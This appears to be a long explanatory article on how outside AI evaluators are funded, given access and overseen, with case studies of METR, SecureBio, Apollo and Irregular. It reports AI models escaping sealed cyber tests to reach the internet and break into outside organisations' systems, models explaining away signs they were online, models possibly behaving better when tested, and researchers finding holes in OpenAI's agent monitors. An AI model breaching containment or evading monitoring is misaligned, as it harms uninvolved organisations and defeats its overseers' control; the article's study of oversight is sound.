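# Oversight of External AI Safety Evaluators by Sponsors, Governments and Advisory Bodies

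## Who evaluates AI developers and who oversees the evaluators

In external AI evaluation, outside organisations test AI models and inspect the companies that build them, usually called developers. Developers also test their own models, and when they release one they often publish a "system card" describing the results. Outsiders test again because a developer has reasons to find its own product safe. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that the developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release also wants better models, quick releases and a strong market position, and that its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early.

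Like developers, evaluators have clients, careers and deadlines, so readers of their reports have reason to ask who checks them. Few rules address this. Embedded evaluators, for example, are outside staff who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

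### What evaluators do

A capability test measures what a model can do, often with its protections switched off. For the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI disabled the filters that block hazardous biology questions so that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, could test the model's underlying abilities. The model scored 68% on questions about niche biology that only a handful of specialists in the world know, about nine points above OpenAI's previous flagship. Irregular, a commercial firm, tested hacking ability in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. That model found a flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote a working attack on it.

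Safeguard tests measure whether a model's protections against misuse work. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio gave it harmless and high-risk biology prompts. The model answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90%.

Some evaluators review a company's security, risk assessments and process for deciding on releases, as well as its models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first to reach the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose. They found that work on company practices was comparatively rare as of December 2025.

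Then there are incident investigations, which start from something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit went in to study what had happened. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team had two days on site at first and six in the end. It handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement it rated well below a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is worth knowing when reading its headline. The team itself acknowledged its reliance on the agents.)

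### Who the evaluators are

The evaluators are nonprofits such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce; commercial firms such as Irregular and Faculty (the AI business of the consultancy Accenture); and government institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman estimates that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on "independent verification organisations", evaluators that a public authority would designate as qualified.

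Government institutes rely on developers for access to models, though not for funding. Brundage and colleagues credit AISI and CAISI with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release, but note that developers take part voluntarily. The institutes do not always publish their evaluations themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes evaluations by AISI and the research organisation Apollo Research as sections.

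The same evaluator can work for a developer and for that developer's regulator. SecureBio tests OpenAI's models before release and also belongs to a consortium that won a three-year contract to help the European Commission monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the EU's AI Act.

### One test from access to publication

Every external evaluation involves roughly the same roles. A sponsor commissions or funds the evaluator, the evaluator tests a developer's model, someone receives the report, and an overseer, if there is one, checks the evaluator's work. One organisation can fill several roles.

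SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several variants of the unreleased model on 26 October 2026. Some had full safeguards, one lacked the classifiers that screen out hazardous biology requests, and one had no biological safeguards. In one task, SecureBio asked the model to help get DNA sequences past the screening that commercial DNA manufacturers use. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even without the classifiers, but the new one refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI sent an updated variant, which refused every request. SecureBio sent OpenAI the final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December.

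The versions with full safeguards had refused the task every time, so the finding concerned a second line of defence. SecureBio thought it still mattered because attackers can bypass classifiers and some trusted customers get a model without them.

Six questions help identify who holds power in a chain like this. The answers below draw on that account and on the principles SecureBio publishes for all its assessments.

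| Question | The GPT-6.2 Astra test |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator? | OpenAI, by granting access to an unreleased model |
| Who pays? | It varies: SecureBio asks some firms to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses which |
| Who sets the scope? | SecureBio chose the methods; OpenAI supplied the model variants |
| Who receives the report? | OpenAI, four days before release; the public saw a summary 15 days after release |
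| Who may publish? | SecureBio, once OpenAI has had a chance to point out confidential business information for redaction |
| Who may sanction? | SecureBio's account names no outside body with that power; its full report includes a review against AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the resources it needs: compute, data, funding and access to the model. In the twelve African evaluation projects it examined, evaluators who controlled only the design had at most partial independence. Governments divide the work in a similar way. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya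 running a model.

Sanctions can also be imposed on the developer for what a test reveals or on the evaluator for testing badly. In the SecureBio case, OpenAI had the most obvious hold over the evaluator, because it could decline to invite the evaluator back.

### Why evaluators need overseeing

One reason to oversee evaluators is that they may depend on repeat business from the developers they assess. Auditors approved the accounts of Enron, the American energy company, and Wirecard, the German payments company, before both collapsed in fraud. Brundage and colleagues cite these cases to warn about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Evaluators of frontier AI have only a few possible clients. When NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, took comments on AI accountability, some commenters raised the same concern, cautioning that an auditor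 can meet every formal test of independence and still be "captured" by whoever pays it.

Evaluators that refuse AI companies' money still depend on them for access. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR quotes its disclosure that work with unreleased models, together with free use of the companies' products, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". For its earlier test of GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio agreed to five business days of access, received four, and cut the scope of its work; AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The companies also choose their reviewers, and Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what those reviewers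 could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

Some evaluators have personal or commercial ties to the developers they evaluate. METR disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some of the people on its project have close personal relationships with such staff. Accenture, whose evaluators are to work inside Anthropic, also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Personal ties are harder to rule out. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary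 expertise has probably met the people they will be checking.

An evaluator with none of these ties could still be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better. Mallen still thinks the results can be quite meaningful, and cites strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. A declaration of interests covers only an evaluator's honesty, but with methods this unsettled, an overseer also has to check the evaluator's competence.

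NTIA warned that strict credentials could shrink an already short supply of evaluators, and suggested that openness about methods and aims may be the most important check on quality. Openness would take fewer resources than a supervisor, but it works only where the evaluator can publish its methods and someone outside has enough access to judge them.

### Advisory and directive oversight

In advisory oversight, a body can review, recommend and sometimes publish, but cannot compel or sanction. In directive oversight, a body can order changes, refuse or withdraw permission to work, or impose penalties. If the evaluator or developer refuses to comply, only a directive body has formal powers left to use.

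Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Many real arrangements fall between the two. An advisory body that is allowed to publish without permission is harder to ignore, because it can embarrass the people it advises. If it needs their consent, its harshest advice is the least likely to be published.

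A duty to respond goes a little further by legally requiring whoever receives the advice to accept or reject it in writing, with reasons. The recipient still makes the decision, but the record shows who rejected the advice and when, and a legislature or court can examine it after an accident.

A funder with no say over an evaluator's findings can still end the evaluator's work by letting a grant run out. How much this matters depends on how easily the funder can withdraw. Adan and colleagues treat an evaluator as controlling a philanthropic grant for as long as it lasts, but as only partly controlling free computing credits from a provider.

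A body's formal powers do not determine how it behaves. A regulator that never uses its penalties is in practice an adviser. If a regulator always adopts an advisory body's recommendations, that body has nearly the power to give orders.

### Signs of lapse, capture and effectiveness

Oversight lapses when it stops in practice because the responsible body has lost its funding or members, has been dissolved, or is no longer consulted. This is the easiest failure to observe, using the share of scheduled meetings that took place, the number of empty seats, the budget, and the date of the last report. A quiet year could also mean there was little to review, so it helps to compare the body's output with the number of model releases and incidents in the same period.

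Capture is hard to see because a captured body keeps meeting and reporting while it serves the interests of those it is meant to check. Shared careers are weak evidence of capture in a field of a few dozen organisations. Stronger signs are that evaluators who deliver bad news lose the next contract, that the scope of an evaluation shrinks at the developer's request, or that findings soften between draft and publication. The best evidence comes from a back-check, in which someone else repeats the evaluator's measurement to test the first report. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true value, so if nearly all the errors favour whoever pays, carelessness is unlikely to explain them.

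Oversight is effective if it makes evaluators' reports more accurate, or developers' conduct safer, than they would otherwise have been. The usual measure is the share of recommendations adopted, but a body can raise that share by recommending only what the recipient already planned to do. An adopted recommendation is better evidence of effective oversight if it was burdensome for the recipient and the change came after it. SecureBio's interim finding meets the timing condition, since OpenAI's updated variant came after the report, and refusals rose from 2.1% to 100%. But the 100% figure comes from the same benchmark that exposed the weakness, so it is poor evidence of how the variant handles other kinds of requests. SecureBio keeps some test tasks private to catch such gaps.

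A clear success by an evaluator would not show that overseeing evaluators does any good. To find that out, someone would have to compare the accuracy of evaluators' reports with and without an overseer, which requires back-checks. These are hard to arrange in AI because a second evaluator needs the same version of the model, on similar terms, from the same developer. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a fresh assessment.

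## Terms Anthropic and OpenAI set for METR, Accenture and other evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Reuters reported that he said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised that OpenAI would do the same and would give evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Days later OpenAI added that they should have "editorial independence". No law required any of this, so each company could decide later what its promises meant, in private negotiations with evaluators it had chosen.

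### Publication terms before the pledges

The promises went well beyond what evaluators were used to. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. The access could also dry up. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and then seemed to get no special access for some time. The list of model evaluations in METR's *Featured Research* jumps from March 2023 to August 2024. (METR spent part of that period setting itself up as a separate organisation, which may explain some of the gap.)

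By 2026 METR could publish its findings, but the terms varied between evaluations. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more editorial independence than evaluators had in earlier engagements. In June, however, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final version, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

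### METR's review of the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research had already visited OpenAI that summer to study how its agents broke into Hugging Face. METR lists the review among its unpaid risk assessments. Reuters reports that the reviewers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting were also influenced by a concern not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident.

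OpenAI did not need a contractual right or a threat to benefit from this pressure. Only the people involved have seen the drafts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes in emphasis and tone were good editing or a softening of the findings. METR and Redwood deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, since most readers would not have guessed it.

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

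On 18 September Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. The evaluators are to attack Anthropic's newest models in search of weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

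Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which Tom's Guide describes as investment in AI safety. The figure therefore doesn't show what Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluations.

Anthropic (2025) announced the commercial partnership in December 2025, before the evaluation work began. The two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture has since become the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty reported that a Claude model was unsafe, it would damage a product that its parent company uses and sells advice on. This second interest would remain even if a government paid for the evaluations, and it is the kind of interest that the evaluators' open letter opposed.

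Accenture is large enough to put 30,000 people through a training course, so it could survive losing Anthropic as a client. It may therefore be less worried about displeasing Anthropic than a specialist firm would be, but it may also have more to gain from Claude's success.

### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, despite pledges of editorial freedom. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking this control as recently as 5 October, about three weeks after Altman's promise. The companies worried that people working inside one laboratory would carry its secrets to a rival. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams as they worked and barring embedded evaluators from working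 at two laboratories at the same time. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

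These replies conflict with the anonymous accounts less than they appear to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the whole text, but a developer that decides what counts as confidential can still remove a good deal of it. One contract that Reuters saw bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they cause more trouble in safety evaluations because an evaluator may need the facts a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model, to explain why the model is risky.

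On 14 October METR proposed its own conditions. It wanted to interview staff privately, which would have been pointless with a company minder watching the team. It also wanted timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones reports that METR said outsiders experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

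### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Anthropic announced the outcome of its talks the next day. It is developing three tiers, which Reuters describes as follows.

| Tier | What evaluators see | Who approves publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrowly scoped investigation | Anthropic | Anthropic can withhold approval altogether |
| Second | More information | Nobody | Anthropic can require them; evaluators can challenge them publicly |
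| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Nobody | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (whether a model's behaviour follows its developers' intentions), according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

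Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories: customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may then describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and argue that the removal was unjustified, without revealing the material.

According to Reuters, METR's staff are also not allowed to see material in these three categories in the first place. METR can hardly contest the withholding of a document it does not know about. Customer data and legal advice are ordinary exclusions, but architecture may matter more, because it partly determines whether a model works through a problem in text that people can read and monitor. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, refers to "certain"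 architecture details, so the exclusion may not cover all of them.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication once the review is done. A trial period is sensible, since a newcomer could misread internal documents, but it means SecureBio must write its review knowing that Anthropic will then decide whether to move it up a tier. SecureBio has more freedom at OpenAI, where it publishes its own summaries.

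It is less clear where Faculty fits. Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights, and it reserves the right to approve what new firms publish, as it does for the first tier. If it applies that rule to Faculty, Faculty will need permission to publish even though Anthropic announced it first and pays it, while METR can publish without permission and is not paid by Anthropic.

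Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to stationing examiners permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a cybersecurity director at Suzu Labs, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he wrote, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped other developers would copy it. METR's own funding need not limit the team to six, since METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

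### What METR has published since

As of late November 2026, METR had published two pieces of work on Anthropic since the announcement, both listed in its *Updates*. A review dated 20 October covers the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's August risk report, and another dated 5 November covers the section on automated research and development.

It is doubtful that either review counts as a report from the inside. METR calls both external reviews, the term it used for similar work in May, before it had anyone embedded. The earlier one appeared only five days after Anthropic announced the access. The new team may have contributed, but the reviews continue a series that began in October 2025.

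METR is also investigating incidents in which Claude models escaped sealed cybersecurity tests, reached the open internet and got into the systems of outside organisations. It had not listed a report on them by late November. A report should reveal more about Anthropic's terms than a review of a document Anthropic chose to write, because the company has less control over what the evidence contains. The Hugging Face review shows that such work can take several visits, so a delay of a few months is not yet cause for concern.

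### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

During the negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing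 the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, a reason unrelated to evaluators. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three fired employees had described. In a statement to NPR, reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it added that all three had broken policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

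No outsider has enough evidence to settle this. Employees with access to dangerous technology can mishandle information, and a company has legal and practical reasons not to publish a personnel file. The former employees also have reason to present themselves as whistleblowers. But OpenAI has confirmed that part of the complaint concerned sharing information with an evaluation group, and other employees could draw a lesson from that without knowing who was right.

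The three asked OpenAI to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it to keep its promise to embed evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor models. OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that clear rules for employees would be an early test of whether it did.

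OpenAI has not used the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, though Korbak feared it would. On 22 October METR reported that one of its staff members and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training runs.

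OpenAI's plans with METR were less settled. OpenAI wrote that it "intend[s]" to conduct two assessments with METR, one of which had been agreed only preliminarily. In the other, METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI chose the run, and METR will set its own priorities within it. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal.

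The terms on publication are clearest for Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its announcement. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its case. It may not publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal.

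OpenAI also approves in advance a list of employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee with a concern about management would therefore have to raise it with an outsider who must tell management. OpenAI recently dismissed two people who say the company blamed their contact with outsiders for the dismissals. Anthropic, by contrast, has told its staff to treat METR's team much like colleagues.

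Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators, but concluded that it does not give them employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord of September and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

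Goodfire hardly counts as an evaluator. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contracting. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | METR and Apollo at OpenAI |
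|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR's own funders; developers supply access and free model use | Anthropic | METR's own funders in METR's case |
| Who sets the scope? | METR, within the limits on access | Anthropic and Accenture, by agreement | OpenAI chooses the subject; METR sets priorities within it |
| Who receives the report? | Anthropic and the public | Anthropic; reporting rules were unsettled in September | OpenAI; Apollo will also publish two reports |
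| Who may publish? | METR, subject to redactions it can dispute | Probably Faculty, with Anthropic's approval | Apollo, subject to redactions and to attestation of what staff say |
| Who may sanction? | Nobody outside; Anthropic can end access | Nobody outside; Anthropic can end the contract | Nobody outside; OpenAI can end access |

### Publishing without a power to compel

Under these terms, METR cannot order a developer to hand over a document, fix a safeguard or delay a release, but it can publish its findings. Whether that is enough depends on how much the developer fears publication compared with sending the evaluators away.

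There is some evidence that developers respond when evaluators publish their findings. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) published both its original assessment and an updated one that reflected changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version. It promised to publish again if the final text altered its opinion. METR could not require the revisions, but Anthropic knew that METR would check them publicly. Expelling evaluators is also embarrassing for a company that has announced their arrival. OpenAI returned to METR in November, three months after a review that revealed the scale of the worst incident in OpenAI's history.

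A developer that ends an evaluator's access will face much the same public embarrassment whether the evaluators were about to report a minor flaw or a disaster, because the public learns only that the developer ended access. But the more serious the finding, the more the report itself would damage the developer. A company is therefore most tempted to end access when evaluators are close to a serious finding, which is when a power to compel access would matter most.

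This problem would be reduced if evaluators kept the right to publish what they had already learned after their access ended. Ending the arrangement would then protect the company only from later discoveries. The evaluators would still lose access to the next model, and METR and Redwood have acknowledged that concern about future access affected how they wrote about the last incident.

Most developers would never need to expel an evaluator, because they can limit its work less conspicuously by choosing a narrower subject, approving fewer interviews or sending documents late. When METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's data, they could not compel OpenAI to fill them, but it supplied the missing transcripts after they pointed out the gaps. Had OpenAI refused, they could have published the refusal to warn readers not to rely on the conclusions. A regulator with a right to the records could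 have obtained the transcripts anyway.

Published findings can reach people with powers that evaluators lack. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Unlike METR, a court can order OpenAI to produce documents, but it acts after the harm has occurred, and it knows where to look partly because someone was able to publish findings.

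## Supervision of Irregular's cyber tests in 2026

An evaluator can do harm by running a test badly, whatever it later reports. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet during hacking tests built by Irregular and got into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

Irregular is a start-up formerly called Pattern Labs. When it announced $80 million of new investment, Irregular (2025) reported millions of dollars in annual revenue and said it worked with laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests that went wrong were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. As in other capability tests, the models ran without many of their usual protections, so safety depended heavily on the test environment containing them.

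### Irregular's part in the four disclosures

Anthropic named Irregular in its first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). In all three incidents, a Claude model reached the internet from Irregular's environment or while interacting with it. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, which occurred in January 2026 during a test by Irregular.

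On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own incident with Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face attack. The News reported that Meta said on 5 August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that Meta was investigating. In September Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. On 18 September Irregular confirmed that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were part of the same issue.

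It is less clear what that issue was. In its mid-August post *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traced it to "a single evaluation scenario" and said the disclosures were not materially separate incidents. But Anthropic had reported that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. One faulty internet setting could have affected several scenarios, so a shared cause is plausible, but a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The difference matters to a customer deciding how many of its past tests to re-examine.

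*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that a single misconfigured environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four laboratories each losing control of a model would reveal something about what models can do. This understates the developers' responsibility. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet.

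### Who was supposed to check the environment

The public accounts don't make clear who was responsible for making sure the tests were offline. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, so Anthropic was relying on an assumption about Irregular's system that neither company had verified. Anthropic blamed both a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and a "misconfiguration". If they never properly agreed on the setup, as "misunderstanding" suggests, Anthropic shares the fault, but a misconfiguration could be Irregular's mistake alone, which is how Meta described it. Irregular wrote that the access was unintentional, but it also promised to document each test's setup and agree on it with customers to prevent future misunderstandings.

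Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs as the tests ran, or reading more of the transcripts afterwards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic added that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, and that its security work earlier in the year had missed "third-party evaluations above all". It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

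That is a sensible rule for a sponsor, since the sponsor decides to hand over a model without its usual protections. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) took a similar view of Meta. In its August letter, the office questioned how Meta authorises reduced safeguards during evaluations, even though press reports had attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular.

Irregular argues that the failures were rare and hard to detect. It said they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and monitoring software struggles to detect an unauthorised attack when the model's assigned task is to carry out attacks. Irregular had checked that the fictional company in one scenario did not share its name with a real one, but missed a little-known website.

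This helps explain why nobody spotted a model straying, but not why the connection was open. A tester could have checked for a connection before the run by trying to reach an outside address. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described preventing internet access as a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular also argued that some tests need the internet to be realistic. That may be true of other tests, but Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that these were offline.

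### Detection and disclosure

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. It initially reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The January incident had gone undetected for about six months.

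Anthropic's first search missed that incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation, before METR had published anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Better records would have made the search easier, because Anthropic could have looked up the affected runs. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a customer may learn months later that a test environment was faulty and be unable to tell which of its runs used it. It recommends that every evaluation leave a record, much as software engineers log which version and configuration they ran, who approved it and what changed.

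| Developer | How it learned of the problem | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | Its own post, 30 July |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | Its own post, 4 August |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | Meta's confirmation on 5 August, after a press report |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | Google's confirmation in September, after a press report |

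Irregular passed Anthropic's warning on to OpenAI only two days after receiving it, but the public had to wait until each developer disclosed its case or a journalist uncovered it. Mann first reported Meta's case in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and the Wall Street Journal first reported Google's.

Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* reports that Google told The Guardian it had seen no need for a public disclosure because the models had done the affected companies no damage. Google made sure that the three companies knew and said it had notified authorities. But other customers and the public also had an interest in how reliable Irregular's tests were, and Google was judging the seriousness of its own model's behaviour.

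The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that Irregular declined to say whether there were incidents beyond those at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular's August post claimed to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google, which Irregular had told in July, had not yet commented. Later, the post refers to "some of the relevant parties". Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but a reader of the first phrase would reasonably have concluded that no other developer was involved.

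It is also unclear who told all the affected organisations. Anthropic contacted those its models had entered. OpenAI reported that the third parties in its case knew, but did not say who had told them. Irregular wrote only that it had "ensured" notification.

### Anthropic's halt and the terms for restarting

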